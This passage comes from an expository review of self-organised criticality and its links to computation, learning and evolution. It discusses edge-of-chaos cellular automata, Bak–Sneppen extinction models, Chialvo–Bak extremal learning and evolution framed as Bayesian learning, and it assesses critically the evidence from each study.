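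Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35 to 130 million weights and tested whether the models preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They separated the sentence pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase did not. For five of six grammatical patterns, the 60-million-weight models reached 80 per cent accuracy sooner on the first group than on the second, and random divisions of the pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced a lag that long. But phrases that appear in a sample of web text probably contain more common words, which may make them easier, and the random divisions do not control for this. Neither study varied a control parameter or tested for a phase transition.

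Wang and Du applied the gradient probe to two families of language models. They used gradients for some of the weight matrices in four sizes of Pico-LM, and the change in the weights between saved copies for five sizes of Pythia. After the start of training, D averaged 0.988 in Pico-LM and 0.996 in Pythia, with no sharp crossing like the one in modular addition. D did not correlate significantly with how performance changed with model size. They explicitly do not claim that a value near 1 establishes criticality or that language-model training is self-organised critical.

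Other properties of the cascades did track performance in Pico-LM, which predicted text better when cascades lasted longer and involved fewer spills per weight in each round. Wang and Du allowed for the falling learning rate, but cascades and performance could still both change steadily during training without one affecting the other. A better test of whether the cascades are related to learning would be to compare models of the same size trained with different algorithms, at the same step.

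## When a critical system performs better, and whether selection finds it

Around 1990, Christopher Langton and Norman Packard proposed that systems compute best at the edge of chaos, and that evolution therefore tends to select systems near it. If they were right, any process that rewards performance could bring a system to a critical point. But the two claims need separate evidence, because a useful state may be hard for selection to reach, and selection may also produce a critical state that brings no benefit.

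### The edge of chaos in cellular automata

Langton and Packard studied cellular automata, in which every cell in a row or grid updates at the same time by the same rule. In Packard's experiment, each cell was 0 or 1, and its next state depended on itself and three neighbours on each side. A rule is a table with 2^7 = 128 entries, one for each pattern of seven cells. Langton's λ (unrelated to the Lyapunov exponent) is the fraction of entries that give 1. Rules with λ near 0 or 1 usually settle quickly into a simple pattern, while rules with λ near 1/2 usually produce disorder. Complex patterns last longest at values between the ordered and disordered ranges. Computation has to store information and carry it over long distances, so Langton expected rules capable of computation to be most common at these intermediate values.

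Packard tested this with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly discards the worst rules and replaces them with recombined and mutated versions of the others. He selected for rules that turned a whole row to 1 if it began with more ones than zeros, and to 0 if it began with fewer. The starting rules had λ spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 100 generations they clustered near 0.24 and 0.83, close to the transitions to chaos, which he had placed at about 0.25 and 0.80.

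Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran a similar experiment with 30 populations of 100 rules and got a very different result. No rules remained near either transition, and most had λ around 0.43 or 0.57. The task favours values near 1/2 because it is symmetric between ones and zeros, so a rule whose table favours zeros will wrongly shrink some small majorities of ones. A rule that Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin had designed for another purpose has λ exactly 1/2 and scored about 0.98, while the best evolved rules reached 0.95. The evolved rules lay to either side of 1/2 because they used a shortcut. Some expanded any large block of ones, since such a block suggests that ones are in the majority. This works best if the table otherwise favours zeros.

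Mutation also pushes λ towards 1/2, because there are about 16 million times as many tables with 64 ones as with 32. When Mitchell and colleagues chose the survivors at random, the populations still gathered around 1/2. Any claim that selection leads to a critical point needs a control of this kind.

Mitchell and colleagues could not explain Packard's result, even after adding a mechanism like his for keeping the population diverse. Their experiment undermines the main evidence for the conjecture but does not refute it, because λ predicts only the average behaviour of many rules. For example, the rule of Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin is in the middle of the supposedly chaotic range but does not behave chaotically. A fair test has to measure each system's behaviour rather than infer it from λ.

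Researchers have since used cellular automata to generate training data. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) reports that models trained on the output of more complex rules did better on other tasks, and suggests that exposure to complexity may be enough to create intelligence. But this finding is about the data, and a network trained on complex data need not be near a critical point itself. The paper also cites a 1993 study, apparently the one by Mitchell and colleagues, as finding that rules near the edge of chaos are more capable, which reverses their conclusion.

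### The widest range of detectable signals

Kinouchi and Copelli (2006), in *Optimal Dynamical Range of Excitable Networks at Criticality*, calculated one benefit of criticality by modelling a sense organ as a random network of 100,000 units. A resting unit becomes active if an outside stimulus or an active neighbour excites it, and then needs a few steps to recover. The control parameter is the branching parameter σ.

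The network's response F is the average fraction of active units. Its dynamic range, in decibels, is

Δ = 10 log₁₀(r₉₀/r₁₀),

where r₁₀ and r₉₀ are the stimulus rates that bring the response 10 and 90 per cent of the way from its spontaneous level to its maximum. If each unit has K neighbours and n possible states (resting, active and n − 2 stages of recovery), the steady response satisfies

F = [1 − (n − 1)F] × [1 − (1 − σF/K)^K e^(−r)].

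The first factor is the fraction of units at rest, and the second is the chance that the stimulus or a neighbour activates a resting unit. For a weak stimulus, the solution is close to r/(1 − σ) when σ is below 1, but proportional to √r when σ is exactly 1. A stimulus 100 times weaker therefore produces a response 100 times weaker in a subcritical network, but only 10 times weaker in a critical one. A supercritical network is active even without a stimulus, and this background activity hides weak signals.

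With K = 10 and n = 5, the equation gives a ratio r₉₀/r₁₀ of 47 (17 dB) for unconnected units. The ratio rises to about 150 at σ = 0.8 and 430 (26 dB) at σ = 1, then falls to about 155 at σ = 1.2. A wide range does not imply fine discrimination, however. Doubling a weak stimulus doubles the response of a subcritical network but raises that of a critical one by only 41 per cent.

Experiments on living tissue agree with the prediction. *Neuronal avalanches imply maximum dynamic range in cortical networks at criticality* (2009) reports that cortical networks had the widest dynamic range when their spontaneous avalanches indicated they were closest to criticality. The paper also interprets this state as the balance between excitation and inhibition, and the experiment is more direct evidence of that balance than of a phase transition.

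Larremore and Shew (2010), in *Predicting criticality and dynamic range in complex networks*, note that the condition σ = 1 applies only if units have similar numbers of connections. When some units have far more than others, activity reaches those units more often and spreads further from them, so a simple average over units can be misleading. Networks with more uniform connections can also reach a wider dynamic range.

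### Memory in recurrent networks

The present state of a recurrent network contains traces of earlier inputs. To be useful, the state must differ when recent inputs differ, but must not depend on how the network started. In an ordered network, the effect of the starting state dies out, but different inputs also lead to nearly the same state. A chaotic network separates inputs strongly, but amplifies differences in its starting state just as strongly.

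In *Real-Time Computation at the Edge of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bertschinger and Natschläger (2004) concluded that only networks near the critical boundary can perform complex computations on a stream of inputs. In a companion study, *At the Edge of Chaos*, Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein (2004) measured how far different inputs separate the network's states. They subtracted both the separation caused by different starting states alone and the immediate effect of the latest input. The remainder peaked very close to the critical line.

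Natschläger and colleagues then trained a linear readout and left the network's own connections unchanged. One task was to determine whether three consecutive past inputs contained an odd number of ones. No weighted sum of the three inputs can compute this, so the network had to combine them nonlinearly as well as remember them. Performance was best near the critical line, both on this task and on average over 50 randomly chosen functions of the last five inputs.

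The neurons also follow a local rule that brings the network to this critical state. If each neuron receives K inputs, the network is critical when flipping one input changes a neuron's output with probability 1/K. With five inputs per neuron, for example, each neuron also feeds five others on average, so a probability of 0.2 means that one change causes one more on average. A neuron can estimate this probability from how close its total input is to its firing threshold. It then shrinks all its incoming weights if the estimate is above 1/K and enlarges them if it is below.

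Networks approached the critical value whether they started in the ordered or the chaotic phase. Their scores on the three-input task rose to match those of networks with hand-tuned weights, and stayed there. Few other studies combine convergence from both sides with a measured gain in performance. However, the target of 1/K comes from the researchers' theory, so the rule steers the network towards a critical value they had already calculated.

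De Arcangelis and Herrmann (2010), in *Learning as a phenomenon occurring in a critical state*, also trained the internal connections. Their networks, typically of 1,000 neurons, had avalanche exponents close to those of a critical branching process. The task was to make one output neuron fire or stay silent according to a logical rule. After a wrong answer, the program strengthened or weakened the synapses that had carried the signal, making larger changes to those closer to the output.

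All the networks could learn OR, about 80 per cent learned AND or XOR, and half learned a random rule with three inputs. The time needed to learn was inversely proportional to the size α of each change, while the success rate scaled as α^(−0.05). Making the changes ten times smaller took ten times as long and raised the success rate by about 12 per cent in relative terms. The results show that a network with critical avalanches can learn, but they don't show that criticality helps, because De Arcangelis and Herrmann ran no subcritical or supercritical networks for comparison. They only suppose that learning would be harder in such networks.

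### Harder tasks favour networks nearer the critical point

A task that depends on several past inputs favours a network with a long memory. Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues (2019), in *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity*, asked whether easier tasks also favour one. They used a neuromorphic chip, whose circuits physically imitate neurons. It had 32 neurons with 32 synapses each, and a local plasticity rule kept activity at about 20 spikes per neuron per second. They chose how many of each neuron's synapses carried outside input instead of signals from other neurons.

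When the network received less outside input, the plasticity rule strengthened the connections between neurons, and the branching parameter approached 1 from below. Priesemann, who helped design this experiment, gives the same explanation for the state of the cortex. Software versions with more neurons produced larger avalanches, as finite-size scaling requires.

A readout from 16 neurons had to report the sum of the last n input bits, or their parity (whether the number of ones was odd). Networks well away from the critical point were best at adding 5 bits, while networks near it were best at adding 25. The best states for computing parity were closer to criticality than the best states for computing the sum. When the researchers switched the same network between strong and weak input, it did better at 5-bit parity in the subcritical state and at 15-bit parity in the nearly critical one.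 Leaving the critical state took about 50 synaptic updates, and returning to it took about 500.

Memory explains the difference. Near the critical point, single neurons still carried information about an input 60 milliseconds later, while further from it they did so for about 20 milliseconds. Hard tasks require information about older inputs, but in easy tasks that information interferes with newer inputs. General measures of information storage and transfer were all highest near the critical point, so peak computational capacity does not guarantee peak performance on every task.

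Reducing the outside input brought the network closer to criticality, but it also weakened each neuron's link to the signal, which could partly explain the poor performance on easy tasks. Cramer and colleagues got similar results by changing the rate of input instead of the number of input synapses, but that also changes how strongly the signal drives the network. Holding the input fixed and adjusting only the connections between neurons would separate the effect of criticality from the effect of input strength.

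Simulations of cortical circuits support the view that the best regime depends on the task. Legenstein and Maass (2005), in *What makes a dynamical system computationally powerful?*, compared 90 combinations of connection length and strength in circuits of 540 spiking neurons. When the task was to sort noisy spike patterns into two classes, the edge of chaos, where the Lyapunov exponent is zero, ran through the region of best performance. But this line doesn't show how wide the region is, and in some of their experiments different kinds of task favoured different regions, so the edge of chaos could match at most one of them. The best target for a criticality loss should therefore also vary with the task.

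Efficient coding is a more general goal than any single task. In *Signatures of criticality in efficient coding networks*, Safavi, Chalk and colleagues (2024) studied networks of spiking neurons that encode a signal, with delays between neurons and noise in the input. The networks performed best at an intermediate noise level and showed signs of criticality near it. In an earlier conference abstract, Levina, Safavi and colleagues (2020) reported that avalanche sizes followed a true power law only in the optimised network.

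The agreement is notable because nobody designed these networks to be critical. But the researchers varied the noise themselves, so the experiment shows only that two special noise levels nearly coincide. It doesn't show that the network moves towards either. Xiao, Zhao and Wang (2026) make the stronger claim in their title, *Efficient coding under constraint drives neural systems towards criticality and sloppiness*. In a sloppy system, most combinations of parameter changes hardly affect behaviour.

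### What selection favours

If the best state depends on the task, selection should lead to criticality only under some conditions. Torres-Sosa and colleagues (2012) used mutation and gene duplication to evolve model gene networks in which each gene is on or off. They selected networks that kept their stable patterns of activity and gained new ones. The networks moved towards the critical point, although criticality was not part of the selection rule. Ordered networks preserve old patterns but rarely produce new ones, while chaotic networks change too easily to preserve what they have.

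Hidalgo and colleagues (2014) selected agents for how accurately their internal states represented their surroundings. The agents evolved close to a critical point when the environments were varied, but stayed away from it when the environments were simple and predictable.

Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2022) evolved simulated animals, controlled by small neural networks, that searched for food. Every population that learned to forage successfully ended up subcritical, though populations with harder tasks stayed closer to the critical point. But populations that had started near the critical point coped better with later mutations and changes in lifespan than equally fit populations that had started subcritical. Criticality may therefore be more useful for evolving good foragers than for foraging itself.

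### Selection at the edge of ergodicity breaking

*Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System* (Lesmana, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines learning with selection in a model of 256 agents. Each agent repeatedly chooses +1 or −1. Fixed random couplings reward some pairs for agreeing and others for disagreeing, so no set of choices suits everyone. Agents learn from past rewards which choice is better, and an agent's temperature sets how often it tries the other one.

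At every step, the program removes the agent whose current choice has the lowest learned value and replaces it with a new agent that has no experience and a random temperature between 0 and 2. The Bak–Sneppen model of evolution also replaces the least fit. Selection acts only on individual success, and the population's temperatures change as a result.

At high temperatures, separate runs of the learning process end with the same overall statistics, which physicists call ergodic behaviour, while at low temperatures each run gets stuck in a different arrangement. Near the boundary, σ, the average number of further changes caused by one changed choice, is 1. In populations without selection, where all agents had the same temperature, σ crossed 1 at a temperature of about 0.30, within the range where separate runs began to produce different results.

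Lesmana and colleagues started some populations hot (σ = 1.14) and others with evenly spread temperatures (σ = 1.03). Both converged to a σ of about 0.95, as did a mildly cold population. In populations of 2,048 agents or more, σ settled at about 1.01. Avalanches of low fitness followed a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude, with an exponent of 1.58, close to the 3/2 of a critical branching process. Three other rules for what newcomers inherit led to the same boundary.

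The proposed mechanism depends on cold agents, which rarely change their choices. Newcomers keep arriving at every temperature, so in a steady state cold agents must die as often as they arrive. A cold agent becomes vulnerable only when a very large cascade changes its surroundings to its disadvantage. Such cascades almost never happen in a subcritical population. They are common in a supercritical one, but there warm agents fluctuate so much that one of them is nearly always the least fit, so cold agents survive and accumulate, which lowers σ. Deaths of cold agents can balance their arrivals only near σ = 1.

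This argument explains why a hot population cools to the critical point, but it explains less well why a cold one would warm up to it. If cold agents cannot die in a subcritical population, their accumulation should lower σ even further. A population that started frozen, with σ = 0.86, stayed at about 0.85 because its newcomers died before they could displace any established agents. A sandpile, by contrast, reaches its critical state from any starting point. The agents' memory also does not evolve, and the population sits clearly at the boundary only when the latest reward makes up about 50 to 80 per cent of each updated estimate.

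Evolved populations earned higher rewards than populations held at any single temperature. Lesmana and colleagues attribute this to critical cascades, which rearrange the agents on many scales and so help them escape poor solutions. However, when they kept the evolved temperatures but stopped replacing agents, rewards fell below those at the best single temperature. The gain therefore requires continued replacement, and replacing the worst-placed part of a system is already a known optimisation method. An experiment that kept replacing the least fit agents while holding the temperatures well above or below the boundary could show how much criticality adds.

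## Extremal dynamics as a model of evolution and of learning

The program of Lesmana and colleagues repeatedly replaced the worst-performing agent. Physicists use the term "extremal dynamics" for this kind of rule, which acts only on the most extreme member of a system. Per Bak and Kim Sneppen applied it to evolution in 1993 with a model of interacting species. Bak later worked with Dante Chialvo on a model of learning in which the connections between neurons take the place of species.

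### The Bak–Sneppen model

The simplest version, which Bak and Paczuski describe in *Mass Extinctions vs. Uniformitarianism in Biological Evolution*, works as follows:

1. Arrange the species in a ring, so that each has two neighbours, and give each a random fitness between 0 and 1.
2. Find the species with the lowest fitness.
3. Give that species and its two neighbours new random fitnesses between 0 and 1.
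4. Go back to step 2.

A new value can mean that a species has evolved into a new form, or that it has died out and another has taken its niche. The neighbours change too because they depend on the species, for example as its predator or prey. Here are three steps with six species, with the lowest fitness in bold:

| Species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.52 | 0.81 | **0.14** | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
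| After step 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.73 | **0.09** | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| After step 2 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.61 | **0.29** | 0.90 |
| After step 3 | 0.52 | **0.44** | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The fitness of species 4 drops from 0.67 to 0.09 only because its neighbour changed, and this makes it the next to be replaced. The lowest fitness rises from 0.14 to 0.44 over the three steps, although no rule requires a new value to be higher than the old one.

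In a large ring, the lowest fitness tends to rise until almost every species is above a threshold of about 0.667. A threshold is easiest to explain if each species affects two others chosen at random from a large population, instead of its neighbours. For any fitness level f, a species is called active if its fitness is below f. Each step removes the least fit active species and draws three new fitness values, of which 3f on average are below f. This is a branching process with σ = 3f. The lowest fitness can rise above f only when an avalanche ends, leaving no active species. As f approaches 1/3, σ approaches 1 and avalanches take longer and longer to end, so the lowest fitness stops rising there.

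The threshold is higher on a ring because active species cluster, so a step often replaces neighbours that were already active. At a threshold of 0.667, two of the three new numbers are active on average. For the number of active species to stay constant, each step must also remove the least fit species and, on average, one active neighbour.

An avalanche in the model is a run of replacements between two moments when no species is below the threshold. Avalanche sizes follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.07 on the ring and 3/2 when the neighbours are random, as in any critical branching process. Newman and Palmer, in *Models of Extinction*, explain that the model reaches this state from any starting point. The model is therefore a clear case of self-organised criticality, with a known feedback and no parameter to adjust.

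The choice of the least fit species needs justification, since nothing in nature searches for it. Bak and Sneppen assumed that the time a species takes to evolve grows as e^(f/T), where f is now its fitness and T depends on the mutation rate. At T = 0.01, a species with fitness 0.25 takes about 150 times as long as one with fitness 0.20, so the least fit nearly always changes first. The model therefore needs a low mutation rate, much as the sandpile needs a slow supply of grains. Newman and Palmer point out that the exponential came from an analogy with physics, not from biology, and may be wrong for real species.

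An earlier model by Stuart Kauffman and Sonke Johnsen lacked this feedback. Evolution froze when each species affected few others and never settled when each affected many. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* notes that nothing in the model drives it to the critical point in between. Kauffman argued that the ecosystem as a whole is fittest there, but selection acts on the fitness of each species, not on the ecosystem's average. In Kauffman and Johnsen's simulations, two coevolving species both did better with different settings than when both had the setting that maximised average fitness.

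### Punctuated equilibrium

Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed in 1972 that a species usually changes little for long periods and then changes quickly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. In the Bak–Sneppen model, the fitness of a single species similarly stays the same until an avalanche reaches it, and then changes many times in quick succession. The lengths of the quiet periods follow a power law.

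Other models produce punctuated equilibrium without avalanches. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* (Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues, 2021) analyses a large population in which mutations are rare. The population spends long periods near saddle points of the fitness landscape, which are peaks in some directions but not in others, and moves on rapidly when a beneficial mutation spreads. Punctuated equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that an ecosystem is critical. Bak and Paczuski also extend the term to bursts of extinction across many species, although they acknowledge that it usually describes changes within a single species.

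### Testing the model against fossils

In 1995 Sneppen, Bak and two colleagues argued that evolution is a self-organised critical phenomenon. They simulated a version of the model in which every species could mutate at each step, with a probability of e^(−f/T), and divided 8,000 steps into 60 intervals. The number of changes per interval rose and fell much like the number of extinctions in Jack Sepkoski's database of marine fossils. They also reported that the lifetimes of fossil genera (groups of related species) follow a power law with an exponent of about 2. But the similarity between the two plots was only visual, and Bak and Paczuski accept that the fossil data are too sparse to test the model's predicted distribution.

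The main difficulty is that geologists date most extinctions only to the nearest stage, a division of time based on rock layers. The past 540 million years or so contain 77 stages, which last from about one to 20 million years. Newman and Palmer plotted a histogram of the number of families that disappeared in each stage, and both a power law and an exponential fit it. When they instead ranked the stages by number of extinctions, which uses the data more fully, a power law fitted only up to about 40 families.

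Newman (1996), in *Self-organized criticality, evolution and the fossil extinction record*, simulated the survival of genera and compared the results with the fossils. The data were compatible with a power-law distribution of extinction sizes. If the distribution is a power law, its exponent is 2.0 ± 0.2, which is too high for the Bak–Sneppen model, whose exponent is never above 3/2. With an exponent of 2, an extinction ten times larger is 100 times rarer, whereas with an exponent of 1.07 it is only about 12 times rarer.

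This mismatch does not refute the model, because its avalanches are made up of evolutionary changes, not extinctions. The avalanches might lead to extinctions whose sizes follow a power law with a different exponent, but the model needs an explicit link between avalanches and extinctions before it can be tested against fossils. Biologists usually keep a new species in the same genus as the species it evolved from, so a database of genera or families would miss many of the changes the model describes.

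The evidence from lifetimes is no stronger. An exponential with a time constant of 40 million years seems to fit the lifetimes of genera better overall, and a power law fits well only between 10 and 100 million years. There are reasons to distrust the data outside that range, such as the recorded lifetime of zero for any genus that appears and disappears within one stage. But the power law's exponent depends on which data one leaves out, and Newman and Palmer consider anything from 1.2 to 2.2 defensible. These values also include 3/2, the exponent for a random walk, which would apply if genera gained and lost species at random and at equal rates.

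Solé and colleagues claimed in 1997 that extinctions are correlated over arbitrarily long times, which would have been more specific evidence of criticality. Newman and Palmer now attribute this result to the method of analysis.

### Extinction by outside shocks

Newman showed that a power law could arise even if species did not affect each other. In his model, each species has a tolerance between 0 and 1. At every step, the program draws a random level of stress, which might represent a meteor impact or a change in sea level. Species with tolerances below that level die out, and new species with random tolerances replace them. A small fraction of the survivors also evolve new random tolerances, because otherwise the vulnerable species would disappear and extinctions would almost stop.

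A rough argument explains the power law. Suppose severe stress is ten times rarer than moderate stress. Species that only severe stress can kill survive about ten times as long, so about ten times as many of them accumulate. Severe stress then kills about ten times as many species, ten times less often. The chance of an extinction of at least size s is then roughly proportional to 1/s, which gives the distribution of sizes an exponent of 2. In Newman's simulations the exponent was 2.02 for Gaussian stress, 1.84 for exponential stress and 1.24 for a distribution with a heavy tail. The power law is therefore robust, but whether its exponent matches the fossil record depends on the unknown distribution of stress.

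There is independent evidence that the largest extinctions had outside causes, such as the impact at the end of the Cretaceous period. Different groups of marine animals also tended to die out at the same times, which suggests a common cause. But mass extinctions account for only about 35 per cent of the families lost, and the causes of the rest are uncertain. Newman's model also conflicts with the data, because it predicts an exponent near 1 for lifetimes, while the working estimate is 1.7 ± 0.3.

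The average extinction rate also stays constant in both models, whereas it declines in the fossil record. Newman, in *Simple models of evolution and extinction*, notes that the rate r falls roughly as 1/t, where t is time. The time spent near each rate is then proportional to 1/r², so the decline alone would give the distribution of extinctions per stage a power-law exponent of 2. This argument does not explain why the rate declines, and it leaves out the large fluctuations around the average.

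As Newman concluded, the size distribution of extinctions therefore does not support self-organised criticality in evolution. The timing of extinctions might better distinguish the stress model from critical models. In the stress model, many vulnerable new species appear after a mass extinction and cause smaller "aftershocks" at a rate that falls as 1/t. Critical models behave quite differently, but the fossil dates may be too imprecise to show which kind of model is right.

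### Learning only from mistakes

Chialvo and Bak, in *Learning from mistakes*, applied extremal dynamics to a network with an input layer, a middle layer and an output layer. They published the model in 1999. The network has to connect each input neuron to a particular output neuron, starting from random connection strengths between 0 and 1:

1. Switch on one input neuron.
2. Fire only the middle neuron to which it is most strongly connected, and then only the output neuron to which that middle neuron is most strongly connected.
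3. If the output is right, change nothing.
4. If it is wrong, weaken both of the connections just used by a small amount δ.
5. Repeat with another randomly chosen input.

Chialvo and Bak also redistributed the lost strength among the other connections into the same two neurons. They think the brain could do something similar. Active synapses would carry a temporary chemical tag, and a general error signal would weaken only the tagged ones.

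The rule stops changing connections as soon as the answer is right, so the winning connection ends up barely stronger than the others. Suppose δ is 0.02 and an input has connections of strength 0.90 to middle neuron A and 0.89 to middle neuron B, which lead to different outputs. If A's output is wrong, its connection falls to 0.88, leaving B's as the strongest. If B's output is right, nothing more changes. If A's output later becomes the right one, a single mistake lowers B's connection to 0.87, and A's is the strongest again.

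Now suppose every right answer strengthened the connection by 0.02, as in Hebbian learning, where neurons that fire together become more strongly connected. After 100 right answers B would be at 2.89, and it would take about 100 mistakes to return to A. *Order-disorder transition in the Chialvo-Bak 'minibrain' controlled by network geometry* gives another reason to learn from mistakes, which is that a system in an unfamiliar situation makes more mistakes than correct choices.

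### What the simulations found

With seven inputs, seven outputs, 300 middle neurons and δ = 0.01, the network learned its first set of connections in a few hundred steps. It then learned five other sets in turn. When the first set returned, the network relearned it much faster. A middle layer ten times larger made learning about 100 times faster, because paths for different inputs were less likely to interfere.

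Chialvo and Bak also used the network to steer an agent after a moving target. The agent tracked the target perfectly after about 250 steps, and recovered after they reversed the network's inputs or randomised three quarters of its connections. When they removed three quarters of the input connections, the agent moved in the wrong direction and did not recover.

Bak and Chialvo, in *Adaptive learning by extremal dynamics and negative feedback* (2001), found that the simplest version of the rule did not retain old sets of connections. This was probably because the penalty could be as large as 1, which pushes a former winner far below competing connections. To remedy this, they weakened a connection by only 0.001 if it had ever contributed to a right answer. They tested this change in a randomly connected network with five inputs, five outputs and 200 other neurons, changing one input's correct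 output at a time. Learning took hundreds or thousands of steps at first, but later changes usually took no more than ten.

The later changes were easy partly because five inputs and five outputs allow only 25 pairs. Once the network had learned them all, it only had to switch between stored paths. Eventually most connections will have been right at some point, and the network loses the distinction that preserves memories, between connections that have been right before and those that never have. Noise also slowed adaptation. Random variations of up to 0.02 in the signals forced the network to keep a gap of at least 0.02 between right and wrong connections where they competed directly, so the connections had to change more when the task changed.

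The rule can also learn tasks that depend on combinations of inputs. Three middle neurons were enough for XOR, and a network with 3,000 learned the parity of up to six bits. Bak and Chialvo report that learning time grows as the 1.4th power of the problem's size, which they measure by the number of input patterns. That number doubles with each bit, so each extra bit multiplies the learning time by about 2.6. The network trained on every pattern, at most 64 of them, so these tests do not show whether it could generalise.

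### The two models side by side

*Self-Organization of Complex Systems* directly compares the models of evolution and learning, with synapses corresponding to species. In both models, failure causes change, and what works stays the same unless something connected to it fails.

| | Bak–Sneppen | Chialvo–Bak |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that change | Species | Connections |
| Selected part | Lowest fitness | Strongest path |
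| When it changes | At every step | Only after a wrong answer |
| Change | New random fitness | Lower strength |
| Side effects | Both neighbours change, however fit they are | The whole path weakens, whichever connection was at fault |
| End point | Avalanches continue for ever | Changes stop once every answer is right |

The last row is the main reason to doubt that the learning model is critical. Chialvo and Bak called its state "probably critical" because many connections are close in strength to the winner. But they did not show that the number of changes after a disturbance follows a power law, and they later wrote that the network perhaps does not generally reach a strict critical state. The minibrain study also found that the network's geometry controls a transition between order and disorder. A designer chooses the geometry, so reaching that transition would require tuning.

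### Comparison with gradient descent

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, so it uses much more information than extremal learning, which uses only the fact that an answer was wrong. In Chialvo and Bak's layered network, a mistake directly weakens two of 4,200 connections, and the next path is largely a guess. Bak and Chialvo acknowledge that learning takes about as long as a random search for each input.

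Gradient descent also usually continues after the answer is right. If a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, cross-entropy loss still has a slope of −0.1 with respect to that class's score, so training raises the score further. This makes the answer more secure but harder to replace with an alternative. Extremal learning stops once the answer is right, which leaves the answer less secure but easier to replace when the task keeps changing.

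Bak and Chialvo expected their rule to work better than backpropagation (the usual way to compute gradients) in deep networks, because the rule's learning time did not increase with the number of layers, and networks trained by backpropagation rarely had more than one hidden layer. That advantage has largely disappeared, since careful initialisation and skip connections now allow gradient descent to train networks with hundreds of layers.

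Extremal learning does not appear to have been scaled to modern image or language tasks. One obstacle is that only one middle neuron fires at a time, so a layer of 300 neurons has only 300 possible responses. If any combination of neurons could be active, the layer would have about 10^90. The rule may be more useful in hardware where gradients are hard to compute. *Learning by mistakes in memristor networks* (2020) applies it to networks of memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them.

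Other researchers have borrowed parts of the idea. Ceccatto, Navone and Waelbroeck (1996), in *Stable criticality in a feedforward neural network*, kept backpropagation but used a sandpile-like store of training examples, in which one new example could set off an avalanche of old ones for the network to relearn. *Steady state particle swarm* describes an optimisation method based on the Bak–Sneppen model. The method keeps a population of candidate solutions, updates only the worst ones and their neighbours, and converges faster than the standard method, which updates them all. This is evidence that changing only what fails can work as a search strategy, but the paper does not test whether the search is critical or whether the strategy could train a large neural network.

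## Biological evolution described as a learning process

Bak modelled evolution and learning with similar rules, but as two separate processes. The physicists Vitaly Vanchurin and Mikhail Katsnelson and the biologists Yuri Wolf and Eugene Koonin instead treat evolution itself as a form of learning that obeys the equations of a neural network. They also suggest that self-organised criticality helps to explain why life has several levels of organisation. The mathematics that connects selection to learning is sound in simple cases, but the argument for criticality is much weaker.

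### Selection as a Bayesian update

Suppose 10 per cent of a population is of type A and the rest is of type B, and that each A leaves three offspring for every one that a B leaves. If p is the share of A, its share in the next generation is

p_next = p × w_A/w̄,

where w_A is the fitness of A (its number of offspring) and w̄ is the average fitness. This is the replicator equation for separate generations. The average fitness starts at 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so the share of A rises to 0.3/1.2, or 25 per cent. In the next three generations it rises to 50, 75 and 90 per cent.

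Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, has the same form. The share p corresponds to the prior probability of the hypothesis, and fitness corresponds to the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90 per cent of the time (hypothesis A) or 30 per cent of the time (hypothesis B), and A starts with a probability of 10 per cent. Each head triples the odds on A, so four heads in a row raise its probability to 25, then 50, 75 and 90 per cent.

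The replicator equation is a special case of an equation that George Price published in 1970. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) starts from Price's equation. If offspring resemble their parents on average, the average of any trait changes by the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by the average fitness. If the trait is 1 for A and 0 for B, this becomes the formula above. In the first generation the covariance is 0.18, and dividing it by the average fitness of 1.2 gives the rise of 15 percentage points.

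The match between natural selection and Bayes' rule is exact only for selection among existing types in a very large population. Selection alone cannot bring in a missing type, just as Bayes' rule cannot raise a prior probability of zero. Mutation can introduce new types, so it has no counterpart in Bayes' rule. In a small population, chance also changes each type's share. Fitness measures how many offspring a type leaves, whereas a likelihood measures how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence, so a type can spread without predicting anything.

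### Variables, loss and timescales

Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, extend the comparison to whole organisms. They divide all variables into trainable ones, which learning adjusts, and non-trainable ones, which describe the current state of the organism and its environment. In a neural network, the weights are trainable and the activity of the neurons is not. The theory defines the loss as

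H = −T log φ,

where φ is fitness and T is a "biological temperature" that measures how random evolution is. At T = 1, tripling the number of offspring lowers the loss by 1.1.

A companion paper, Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Thermodynamics of Evolution and the Origin of Life*, adds quantities from thermodynamics. The main correspondences are:

| Thermodynamics | Machine learning | Evolution |
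|---|---|---|
| Microscopic state | Training data (non-trainable) | State of the environment |
| Large-scale variables, such as volume | Weights and biases (trainable) | Genotype and phenotype |
| Energy | Loss | −T × log fitness |
| Temperature | Temperature | Randomness of evolution |
| Free energy | Free energy | Potential to adapt |
| Chemical potential | Usually none | Cost of making one more variable adaptable |
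| Number of molecules | Number of neurons | Effective population size |

The genotype is an organism's genetic sequence, and the phenotype is its observable traits. Which of them is learning depends on the timescale. The environment can change within seconds, and a bacterium can respond within minutes or hours by switching on the genes for digesting a different sugar. A new mutation usually takes many generations to spread, so over one lifetime the phenotype adapts while the genome is effectively constant. Over thousands of generations, the variable parts of the genome adapt too, and only a core of essential genes stays fixed.

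Vanchurin and colleagues propose that the same learning equations apply at every timescale, with a different learning rate at each. Genes, cells, organisms and populations can then all be units of selection, and what lowers the loss at one level may raise it at another. An infected cell that kills itself, for example, benefits the organism. The theory makes selection above the level of the organism essential, although biologists still dispute how important it is.

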